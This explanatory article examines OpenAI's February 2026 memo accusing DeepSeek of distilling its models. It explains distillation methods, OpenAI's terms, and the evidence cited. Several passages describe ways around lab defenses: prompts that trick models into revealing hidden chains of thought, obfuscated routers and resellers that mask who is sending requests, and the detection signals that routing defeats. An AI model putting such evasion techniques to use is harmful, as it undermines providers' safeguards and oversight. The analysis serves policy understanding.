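# OpenAI's February 2026 memo to the House China committee on DeepSeek

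## The memo, the parties and the earlier accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other leading American labs. The alleged method was distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. OpenAI told the committee that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its defenses. It also said DeepSeek was using the outputs to train the successor to R1, the model that had made DeepSeek widely known a year earlier. Bloomberg and Reuters reported the memo the same day, and the Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's account.

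OpenAI had been making the accusation privately since shortly after R1 came out, and the House China committee had included a version of it in a report published in April 2025. In the 2026 memo, OpenAI added that the practice had continued for another year despite its attempts to stop it, and had grown more sophisticated. Some passages of the memo concern Chinese developers in general, and OpenAI also mentioned occasional activity from Russia.

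### OpenAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, is both DeepSeek's accuser and its competitor. It charges for its best services, while DeepSeek's chatbot has no monthly subscription fee. Bloomberg's reporters noted that widespread distillation could therefore threaten the business of companies like OpenAI that have invested billions of dollars in infrastructure. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft are best placed to see who has been querying OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in how Congress interprets that evidence. It is therefore fair to ask for independent support for the memo's claims, though not to dismiss them because of that interest.

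Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and controls it. News reports usually describe the company as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm that Liang also founded. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who covered the memo for Reuters, called High-Flyer the parent; neither company responded to them. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, used Chinese corporate filings to describe a more complicated structure, in which a partnership named Ningbo Cheng'en owns 99% of DeepSeek and Liang holds a majority stake in the partnership. The committee treated DeepSeek and High-Flyer as legally distinct firms that function as one, citing $420 million in initial funding and a shared supercomputer, Firefly, with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. "Parent" therefore describes the funding and Liang's control reasonably well, but describes the shareholdings poorly.

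DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. R1 is also a reasoning model, which writes out its step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. OpenAI had its own reasoning models, the o-series, and later told the House committee that DeepSeek, not an American lab, was the first company to deploy a replica of them.

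DeepSeek's models caused alarm because they were cheap. The company reported low training costs and modest hardware needs, and its models shook markets in early 2025. American companies were spending heavily on chips, and the US government was restricting China's access to the best ones, both presumably on the assumption that a leading model needs a great deal of computing power. A cheap Chinese model of similar quality put that assumption in doubt.

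The day after the memo, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, questioned DeepSeek's low reported costs in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). It argued that if DeepSeek sped up its training by drawing on more advanced Western models, those costs leave out part of what R1 took to make, because other companies had paid to develop those models. The House committee also disputed the low-cost account, citing an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The two objections are independent, since a company can own many chips and also distill other models.

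### The Select Committee

OpenAI sent the memo to the House's select committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the Select Committee or the House China committee. The House created the committee in January 2023. According to U.S. Congress records, the founding resolution gives it no authority to act on bills and limits it to investigating China's economic, technological and security progress and recommending policy.

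Its investigative powers are more substantial. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee*, which apply to the Congress that began in January 2025, allow the chair to issue subpoenas on his own authority. Members adopt reports by majority vote. Witnesses at hearings testify under oath, but OpenAI's memo was correspondence, so the oath did not cover it.

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired the committee in February 2026. He had held the post since April 2024, and the Speaker had kept him in it for the new Congress (Office of Speaker Johnson, *The Select Committee will continue under the leadership of Chairman John Moolenaar*, 2025). The ranking member, the committee's senior Democrat, was Ro Khanna of California, who had been in the role for barely five weeks. The House Democratic leader had named him on 5 January (Jeffries, *Leader Jeffries Statement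 on the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, 2026) to succeed Raja Krishnamoorthi, who had led the committee's Democrats for three years, including during its 2025 investigation of DeepSeek.

The committee had already made up its mind about much of this when OpenAI wrote to it. Two weeks earlier, on 29 January, Moolenaar had sent the Secretary of Commerce a letter about technical support that Nvidia gave DeepSeek and the Chinese military's later use of the results. He drew on documents produced to the committee, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release. That letter was about chips, but the committee had also reached its conclusion on distillation the previous spring.

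### The accusation from 2024 to 2025

The first reported observation came as early as 2024, before R1's release, when Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The API is the interface through which software sends requests to OpenAI's models and receives their answers.

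After R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization. OpenAI said the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models and were trying to identify who was behind them. DeepSeek was among the suspects. Engadget reported this in *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, whose headline shows that OpenAI was already being told it was in no position to complain.

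Accounts differ on how much OpenAI was claiming at this point. FDD later wrote that both companies had claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. Bloomberg described only an investigation into whether DeepSeek had taken data.

David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, was less tentative. He told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times gives no detail of the evidence, and Sacks may have been relying on what OpenAI and Microsoft had found. He also said that DeepSeek was "squeezing more juice" out of older chips, which sounds like credit for its engineering. If so, even the bluntest official statement of early 2025 allowed for more than one explanation of R1.

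In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and urged the administration to make sure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevailed over an authoritarian rival. The title of the 2026 memo uses nearly the same phrase, and in that memo OpenAI also made its charge against DeepSeek part of a broader argument about national security.

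The year's most specific accusation came on 16 April 2025, when the Select Committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Distillation was one of its four findings. The others were that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, manipulates its answers to suit Chinese propaganda, and appears to run on advanced Nvidia chips, many of them types now restricted from export to China. SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) noted that both parties supported the report.

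To support its distillation finding, the committee printed a passage that OpenAI had sent it. OpenAI reported that "DeepSeek employees circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs", which a developer can use to build a reasoning model faster and at lower cost. It said that R1 showed "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" consistent with the behavior of OpenAI's own models. It also said it had found DeepSeek employees using OpenAI models to "grade model responses and filter and transform training data". It added that DeepSeek had "likely also used leading open-source AI models" to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

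The claims that DeepSeek's employees extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models and used them to grade and filter data would rest on OpenAI's own review, and the committee did not publish the underlying material. Outsiders can more easily examine the claim that R1 resembles OpenAI's models, because anyone can test R1. The claim about open-source models is the only one OpenAI qualified with "likely", and using those models takes nothing from OpenAI.

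The committee went beyond OpenAI's passage, writing that DeepSeek personnel had worked under aliases and had bought dozens of accounts through "a sophisticated network of international banking channels" to hide who they were. It added that American industry leaders, whom it did not name, had "high confidence" that this had happened. The committee cited a document in its own files for OpenAI's passage, but no document for the aliases or the banking.

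The committee's verdict also varies in strength within the report. The strongest version is in the list of findings, where the committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques". It titled the chapter on the subject "DeepSeek's Potential Unauthorized Distillation of U.S. AI Models", and in the chapter's text it described a violation of American companies' terms of service, which is a breach of contract and not obviously a crime. The committee also proposed a government role ten months before OpenAI's memo, recommending that a federal agency develop security standards to help AI developers guard against distillation.

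Later witnesses have treated the 2025 claims as better confirmed than they were. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to the Select Committee in April 2026. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) said that independent reporting had corroborated the committee's finding, and cited two articles from 29 January 2025. Their headlines suggest that one is a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's own inquiry and the other a Fortune story about Sacks's remark. If that is all they contain, they show only that the accusation had been made. The committee's finding also relied on OpenAI, so the April 2025 report and the February 2026 memo are not independent evidence against DeepSeek.

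After DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some AI developers claimed that it had also drawn on Google's Gemini models, according to FDD.

### Timing and publication

By February 2026 R1 was a year old, and FDD wrote that DeepSeek was reportedly preparing to release a major new model in the coming months. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were expected to release models over the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, five days after OpenAI sent the memo. Many of them hoped to repeat R1's success of the year before. Congress would therefore have OpenAI's explanation before it saw the next round of Chinese models, though it would be a guess to say that OpenAI chose the date for that reason.

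Washington was also arguing about chip exports to China. At the end of 2025 President Trump had moved to let Nvidia sell China its H200 processors, which are about 18 months behind its leading Blackwell line, and many in the capital feared that better chips would speed up DeepSeek's progress. FDD treated distillation as a way for Chinese firms to get around the export controls, and on that view chip restrictions alone would not hold DeepSeek back.

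Google published a report on distillation attempts against Gemini on 12 February, the same day as OpenAI's memo. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed on 23 February with a public accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms.

OpenAI titled its letter "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Accounts differ on how it became public. FDD wrote that OpenAI "publicly released" it, but Bloomberg said it had "reviewed" a memo and Reuters said it had "seen" one, which is how reporters usually describe a document that someone has passed to them. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, linked to an online copy two months later in her written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). That copy is on a server that Bloomberg uses for documents,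 so Bloomberg most likely obtained the letter and posted it.

Some early summaries of the memo were unclear about whom OpenAI was accusing of what. FDD, for example, reported OpenAI as claiming that DeepSeek relied on unauthorized resellers, who sell access to a model without its owner's permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the sentence from the memo, in which OpenAI wrote that it had seen "Chinese companies rely on networks of unauthorised resellers" and did not name DeepSeek.

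## What distillation is and which uses OpenAI forbids

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most AI developers use the technique, and OpenAI has sold tools for it. Its complaint about DeepSeek is therefore limited to whose model was the teacher, whether the owner had agreed, and what kind of model the student became.

### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked at Google and wanted to shrink their own models. The most accurate systems of the time were often ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks. Ensembles needed too much computation to serve large numbers of users, so the three looked for a way to transfer what an ensemble had learned to a single small network. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown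 that this was possible.

The method uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Given a photograph of a BMW, a network may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot". That difference contains information about how the network generalizes that the label "BMW" alone does not. Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets.

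A good teacher, however, usually puts nearly all the probability on one answer. It might give a handwritten 2 one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and numbers that small have almost no effect on the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened the probabilities with a setting called temperature. The network's last layer computes a raw score $z_i$ for each answer, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

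$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores for three answers are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 2, the formula halves the scores first, which brings the probabilities closer together.

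| Temperature | Answer A (score 2) | Answer B (score 1) | Answer C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The ranking stays the same at every temperature. But raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases B's probability from 37% of A's to 61%, which gives the student a much stronger signal about the runner-up.

The developer then computes the student's own probabilities, $p_i$, at the same temperature and adjusts the student to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets:

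$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A developer who also has the correct answers can add a second term that rewards the student for getting them right. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the second term than on the first. They multiplied the first term by $T^2$, because softening shrinks the adjustments that term makes to the student by about that factor. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

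They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets, at temperature 20, its errors fell to 74. In another test they removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student at first answered "3" far too rarely, but after they corrected one internal setting it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

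### Distillation through an API

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer can apply the 2015 method at every step, but as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, this requires the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities and a tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens) that both models share. The strongest commercial models usually provide neither, so a customer who uses one as a teacher through an API gets only text.

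Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had worked out a method that needs only text, in research on machine translation. They had the teacher translate the training sentences and then trained the student on those translations, as if a human translator had written them. In today's setting the developer collects $N$ prompts $x_i$ with the teacher's replies $y_i$, and trains the student to reduce this loss:

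$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of a reply, $y_{i,<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives that token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.25, the token adds 1.39 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds 0.69. Although another model wrote the examples, this is otherwise ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a model on example answers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

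The student gets less information this way. If the teacher happened to write answer A in the case above, the student's target would be 1, 0 and 0 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A developer can recover some of that information by asking repeatedly. A hundred replies would contain answer A about 67 times, B about 24 times and C about 9 times, and training on all of them would push the student toward the original probabilities. Kim and Rush give the general result that the loss on generated text, averaged over the teacher's replies, equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full distribution. Nobody can collect every possible version of a long reply, but this averaging is one reason a developer who distills through an API benefits from sending many queries.

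Distillation may work well even without the teacher's probabilities. On English-to-German translation, Kim and Rush found that training on the teacher's text worked better than matching its word-by-word probabilities, and on Thai-to-English it worked about as well. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. These were small translation networks, and the researchers owned the teacher, so the results are weak evidence about how well a rival could copy a modern chatbot, but they suggest that a company cannot prevent distillation just by withholding probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, calls training on the teacher's text the dominant approach.

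A student trained on a teacher's replies picks up the teacher's decisions, such as what the answer is, along with its phrasing and tone, which the developer may not want. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* treats the style as a drawback, because part of a small student's training goes into imitating it. This copying of style is presumably why OpenAI pointed to "phrase patterns" in R1 when it wrote to the Select Committee in 2025.

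Distillation does not transfer the teacher's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot be used to "steal" a model wholesale. The developer still needs its own base model, computing power and training process, but distillation lets it shorten or skip some stages.

### Four uses of a teacher's output

The memo and later analyses name four ways a developer can use a teacher's output: extracting its chains of thought, generating synthetic data, cleaning existing data, and grading answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, connects each to a stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult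 problems and is rewarded for solving them.

**Chain-of-thought extraction** gives the student worked solutions. The loss above is a sum over tokens, so a bare answer of "12" trains the student on one or two tokens, while a full solution trains it on hundreds, including those that choose a method and check intermediate results. Developers can use these texts in pre-training or fine-tuning. Many American companies hide their models' chains of thought to prevent such training, and people who want them write prompts that trick the model into revealing them. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes a less direct method. The developer submits its own chain of thought and asks the teacher to criticize and improve it, and the corrections show how the teacher would have reasoned.

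**Synthetic data** is the broadest category. Good human text is limited, but a teacher model can produce as many new examples as the developer will pay for. The developer also chooses the prompts, so it can target a skill its own model lacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematics and science, coding and software tool use, and image interpretation among the usual targets.

**Data cleaning** improves text that the developer already has. The teacher flags duplicates, junk and errors, including subtle reasoning mistakes in worked solutions, and the developer deletes or repairs them. If the developer only deletes, the student may never train on text the teacher wrote, but it still benefits because fewer of its examples are wrong.

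**Grading** supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. The student answers a question, the teacher scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The teacher's ability matters most where answers are hard to check. As CNAS observes, almost any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether someone has moved a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking anything takes a very capable one. Grading can also take the form of preferences. The teacher picks the better of two answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict its choices. The usual formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets

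$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r_A-r_B)\right)}$$

so that a one-point lead means A should win about 73% of the time. Once the developer has the reward model, it can score as many of the student's answers as it likes without going back to the teacher.

A grade contains much less information than a worked solution, but it applies to what the student wrote. Training on copied text never shows the student how to recover from its own mistakes. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to get the same advantage without asking the teacher for grades. It trains a second model, a discriminator, to score the teacher's replies above the student's, and trains the student to close the gap between the scores. The Frontier Model Forum also includes this method in its list.

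Each of these requests looks ordinary on its own. Teachers ask chatbots to grade essays, and programmers ask them to explain their reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method it describes also has benign uses, which makes adversarial uses hard to detect.

### Two definitions in the press

Bloomberg and Reuters explained distillation differently on the day of the memo. Bloomberg's report, as printed in the Taipei Times, said that one model "relies on the output of another for training purposes" to develop similar capabilities. Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026) describes an older, more powerful model evaluating "the quality of the answers coming out of a newer model".

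Bloomberg's wording covers all four uses, since a grade or a verdict on a piece of data is also an output. The Reuters wording covers only grading. It leaves out extracting reasoning and generating synthetic data, and it doesn't fit the original method, in which the teacher never assesses the student's answers. The teacher also need not be older. The difference affects how readers understand the accusation. Reuters quotes OpenAI as writing that DeepSeek employees developed code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". A reader relying on the Reuters definition would picture DeepSeek submitting its own model's answers for grading, but OpenAI's sentence is at least as consistent with DeepSeek collecting answers in bulk and training on them.

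### What OpenAI's terms say about outputs

OpenAI has one contract for individuals and another for businesses and software developers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect six weeks before the memo, cover individual users of ChatGPT. Among the things a user may not do is this:

> Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI.

"Output" means whatever a user receives from the service in response to their input. API customers agree to a longer version. In the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement, OpenAI barred them from using Output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". They could still use it to build models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they did not distribute or sell those models, and to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its own service.

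A newer version of that agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies. OpenAI is unlikely to have dropped the ban, because it kept the ban in the consumer terms that also took effect that day. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) already included the ban and both exceptions well over a year before R1.

Under both contracts, the customer owns the Output. OpenAI assigns its rights in the text to the customer and restricts only how the customer may use it. The restriction is therefore contractual, and breaking it does not necessarily break the law.

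The word "develop" appears to cover cleaning and grading as well as training on the teacher's text, because a company that uses a model's verdicts to choose its training data is using them to develop its own model. "Compete" is less clear, and OpenAI doesn't define it in either contract.

The two contracts also differ on automation. ChatGPT users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". API customers may not extract data "other than as permitted through the Services", but automated collection is the normal way to use an API. Collecting outputs with code would therefore be enough to breach the consumer terms, while on the API it would be a breach only because of its purpose or how the customer got access.

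Policy writers call the forbidden practice adversarial distillation, but they disagree about what the term covers. The Frontier Model Forum uses it broadly, to mean roughly distilling another company's model without permission, usually through disguised access, to build a rival. CNAS restricts it to models built for a foreign adversary or for organizations under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that copied ChatGPT would fall outside the CNAS definition but would still breach OpenAI's terms, just as a Chinese company would.

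### Where the line falls in practice

A lab can distill its own model without anyone's permission. It can also read all of the teacher's probabilities, so it can use the original method in full. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate. Developers are similarly free to distill an open-weight model if its license allows it. CNAS cites the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation in developing Olmo 3.

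OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) also announced tools to help customers distill its models. A customer could store the replies of a large model such as GPT-4o, use them to fine-tune the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and test how closely the student matched the teacher on the customer's own task. The second exception in the business terms permits this. OpenAI loses little by allowing it, because the student is another OpenAI model and the customer pays OpenAI to train and run it.

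OpenAI offered these tools when it wrote to the committee but has since begun to withdraw them. Its *Deprecations* page shows that it closed fine-tuning to new organizations on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027. It scheduled the testing tool to shut down on 30 November 2026. The page gives no reason related to distillation.

The status of academic research is less settled. Scholars often train small models on the output of large commercial ones. *StatLLaMA* (2026), for example, describes a statistics model trained partly on answers collected through a teacher model's API. Toner says that people largely regard such work as legitimate as long as the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor. But OpenAI's contracts contain no exemption for research, and OpenAI repeats the ban in its *Education Terms*, which cover teachers.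 A researcher who trains a model on the output of OpenAI's models therefore has to argue that the new model does not compete with ChatGPT. That seems right for a narrow model, such as one specialized in statistics, but is harder to maintain for a general one that anyone can download.

The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that in the memo OpenAI described university research labs, as well as Chinese AI companies, as using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors. That passage is about Chinese institutions in general, not DeepSeek.

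Using OpenAI's outputs to build a rival general-purpose model is the clearest violation of its terms. OpenAI accepted in the memo that distillation has "legitimate use cases", but wrote that it does not allow customers to use its outputs to "create imitation frontier AI models that replicate our capabilities". The contract covers more than frontier models. A company that used ChatGPT's answers to train a modest customer-service bot, and sold it in competition with OpenAI's own products, would breach the terms even though the bot was far less capable than a frontier model. If DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleges, it broke both the contract and the narrower rule in the memo, since R1 is a general reasoning model that competes directly with OpenAI's.

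The exception for classifiers leaves a gap even here. A rival could use OpenAI's model to label a sample of documents as good or bad, train a small in-house filter on those labels, and then run the filter over the data for its main model. The filter alone appears to qualify for the exception, because it sorts data and never leaves the company. But OpenAI's outputs would still have indirectly helped to develop a competing model. OpenAI would presumably call this a breach, though the wording does not clearly settle it.

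In the last case, the developer has no contact with OpenAI. People have posted a lot of ChatGPT's writing online, and a developer that gathers web pages for pre-training will pick some of it up. This is technically a diluted form of distillation, since the student learns to reproduce text the teacher wrote and may acquire some of the teacher's phrasing. But the developer did not request the text and may not know it is there. DeepSeek has offered this kind of explanation for its own models.

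OpenAI has little basis for a contract claim in that situation. A developer without an account has not agreed to OpenAI's terms. Even for a developer with an account, text from a stranger's web page seems to fall outside the ban, because under the business terms responses "generated for other users are not considered Customer's Output". But that sentence comes from a clause about ownership, and OpenAI could argue that it was never meant to limit restrictions elsewhere in the agreement. Hartford goes further in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, arguing that because users own their output, they can publish it under an open license, and others can then train even competing models on it without OpenAI's restrictions "following the data".

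Hartford's reading is plausible for text that people published for their own reasons. It is much less convincing if a company has someone else collect the replies and hand them over, because the collector has made the promise to OpenAI and the company knows what it is getting. Student models trained in these two ways might be impossible to tell apart by their answers alone, so we need evidence of how the developer got the text to decide which case applies.

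## What OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees did

In its accusation against DeepSeek, OpenAI focused on how the company's employees reached American models and collected their answers, and said much less about what DeepSeek then built. It accused DeepSeek directly in two sentences of the memo, one about disguised access and the other about code. Its passages on resellers, university labs and increasingly elaborate methods were about Chinese developers in general.

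### Disguised access

OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so DeepSeek's engineers in Hangzhou cannot simply sign up for ChatGPT. According to Reuters, OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions". The methods involved "obfuscated third-party routers" and other ways of masking where requests came from. A third-party router passes requests from many users to many models, so OpenAI may see only the router as the source of a request. OpenAI did not identify the routers or explain the other ways of masking requests.

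OpenAI keeps the records of its own service, so it can readily observe what accounts do. The link from the accounts to DeepSeek is more of an inference. "Associated with" could describe an account registered to a company email address, which would be good evidence, or one that had merely shared a network address with a known employee, which would be much weaker. Bloomberg's reporters, in the Taipei Times, were more cautious than the sentence Reuters printed, writing that an internal review "suggests" that such accounts tried to get around OpenAI's controls. The hedge may be their own or come from another passage of the memo.

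The sentence is also about employees, who could in principle break another company's rules without their employer's knowledge. That seems unlikely if several of them were building ways to reach a competitor's models over many months. OpenAI clearly meant to accuse the company, since it wrote elsewhere in the memo of DeepSeek's own efforts to "free-ride", but it did not say who had told the employees to do it.

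OpenAI's 2025 statement to the committee, which CyberScoop attributes to an unnamed executive, was about "guardrails", here meaning limits on what a model will reveal, rather than access restrictions, which limit who may use it. A router helps only with access restrictions, because a hidden chain of thought is hidden from a disguised customer too. Bloomberg blurs the difference by describing routers as a way around "existing guardrails". The 2026 sentence is therefore a new allegation, and in one respect a narrower one, since OpenAI did not say in it what the employees took.

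Masked access doesn't by itself show distillation. OpenAI's block applies to everyone in mainland China, so a DeepSeek programmer using ChatGPT to fix a bug would also have to disguise where the request came from. Many people there get around similar restrictions. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, described resold access to Claude on the shopping site Taobao, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. Most of those buyers presumably wanted a chatbot or a coding assistant. They were breaking the rules on access, but that is a different offense from training a rival model, and OpenAI needed its second sentence to connect the two.

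### Code for collecting outputs

In that sentence OpenAI wrote that "DeepSeek employees developed code to access US AI models" and to obtain outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways", meaning that software sent the prompts and saved the replies. A person might collect a few hundred answers in a day by hand, while a simple program can collect that many in minutes and run all night. API customers normally automate collection too, so the important part of the claim is that the outputs were for distillation.

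This is the stronger of the two charges because OpenAI introduced it with "We also know", accused employees rather than accounts, and stated a purpose. It is also broader, because "US AI models" includes models from Google, Anthropic and others.

OpenAI did not explain how it knew. In its own logs, it could have seen requests arriving at a speed and regularity that only software would produce, and prompts useful mainly for training. It could not have seen DeepSeek's code there, or requests to other companies' models. OpenAI may have heard from other labs or found published code. Or DeepSeek's employees may have used ChatGPT to help write the software, in which case OpenAI would have had the conversations. That would also explain the odd phrase about accounts "developing methods". This is only a guess, though, and without knowing OpenAI's basis, the committee could treat "we know" mainly as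 a statement of OpenAI's confidence.

### Claims about Chinese developers in general

OpenAI told the committee that "the majority of adversarial distillation activity" on its platform "appears to originate from China, and occasionally from Russia". The word "appears" is appropriate because routers disguise where requests come from. OpenAI could also count only the activity it had caught, and if it looks hardest at traffic with signs of a Chinese source, it will find more distillation there. Google's report of the same day gives a more mixed picture of the attempts against Gemini. The Deep View quotes Google as describing extraction attempts by "private sector entities all over the world" and by researchers.

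OpenAI also said that Chinese actors had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to multi-stage pipelines that combine different uses of a model's output. For example, a developer might have a model write new mathematics problems, discard the faulty ones, and later grade the student model's attempts. CNAS quotes OpenAI as calling the pipelines a "maturing ecosystem". CNAS itself writes that other methods have "joined" chain-of-thought extraction, which suggests that developers still use the older method too.

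Much of such a pipeline would be invisible to OpenAI. It receives the requests sent to its own models, but the developer sorts the data and trains the student model elsewhere, and may use other companies' models for some stages. OpenAI would have to infer the pipeline from the prompts, for instance if batches of requests for new problems regularly came before batches of requests to check solutions. That inference is reasonable, but less reliable when the requests come from different accounts.

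OpenAI's claim about networks of "unauthorized resellers" likewise concerned Chinese companies in general. The House Select Committee on the CCP later gave examples of such businesses. One, CloseAI, advertises "model distillation training" as a use for its service and says its customers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Tsinghua University and Peking University. The committee took this from CloseAI's website, and a reseller has reason to boast about famous clients. The committee did not list DeepSeek among the customers. It said in a footnote that it had not confirmed whether the American labs knew of each service or had traced abuse to it.

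OpenAI's charge against Chinese universities is vaguer. It called their use of its models "highly beneficial" for creating competitors but did not say that any university had built one. Some published work fits the description. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers. In one, researchers at Xidian University and a police counterterrorism laboratory collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They corrected the weaker answers by hand and used the results to improve their own model. In another, members of a Chinese military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarize computer code.

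These papers confirm that Chinese institutions train on OpenAI's outputs, sometimes for military or police purposes. They are weaker evidence that universities are helping to build rivals to ChatGPT, since a tool for summarizing code doesn't compete with it. Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from a model's defenses. But the paper's title is about planting backdoors in federated learning, where several parties train one model together, which has little to do with evading OpenAI's monitoring.

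### How routers and resellers hide a customer

A lab that suspects distillation can check four kinds of evidence, which CNAS calls signals: what the prompts ask for, who owns and pays for the account, where on the internet the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. The lab can see all four when a customer uses its API directly.

When a request goes through a router, the lab sees the router's credentials and network address instead of the customer's, so a request from Hangzhou looks like any other the router forwards. The company running a commercial router may have records that would identify the customer, but it has no obligation to share them with the lab. A developer can also run routing software itself, in which case no third party has such records.

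Most people use routers for ordinary reasons. OpenRouter, for example, gives programmers a single connection to models from many companies, so they can pick the cheapest one for a task or switch when a supplier has an outage. If OpenAI refused all traffic from routers, it would lose legitimate customers along with any distillers.

Routers also split traffic between companies that offer the same model, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. Each company keeps its own records, so a developer that sends half its requests to each will look to both like a customer half its size. The cloud companies also compete on privacy, which limits what they can pass on. Amazon, for instance, promises not to share its customers' prompts and answers with the companies whose models it hosts.

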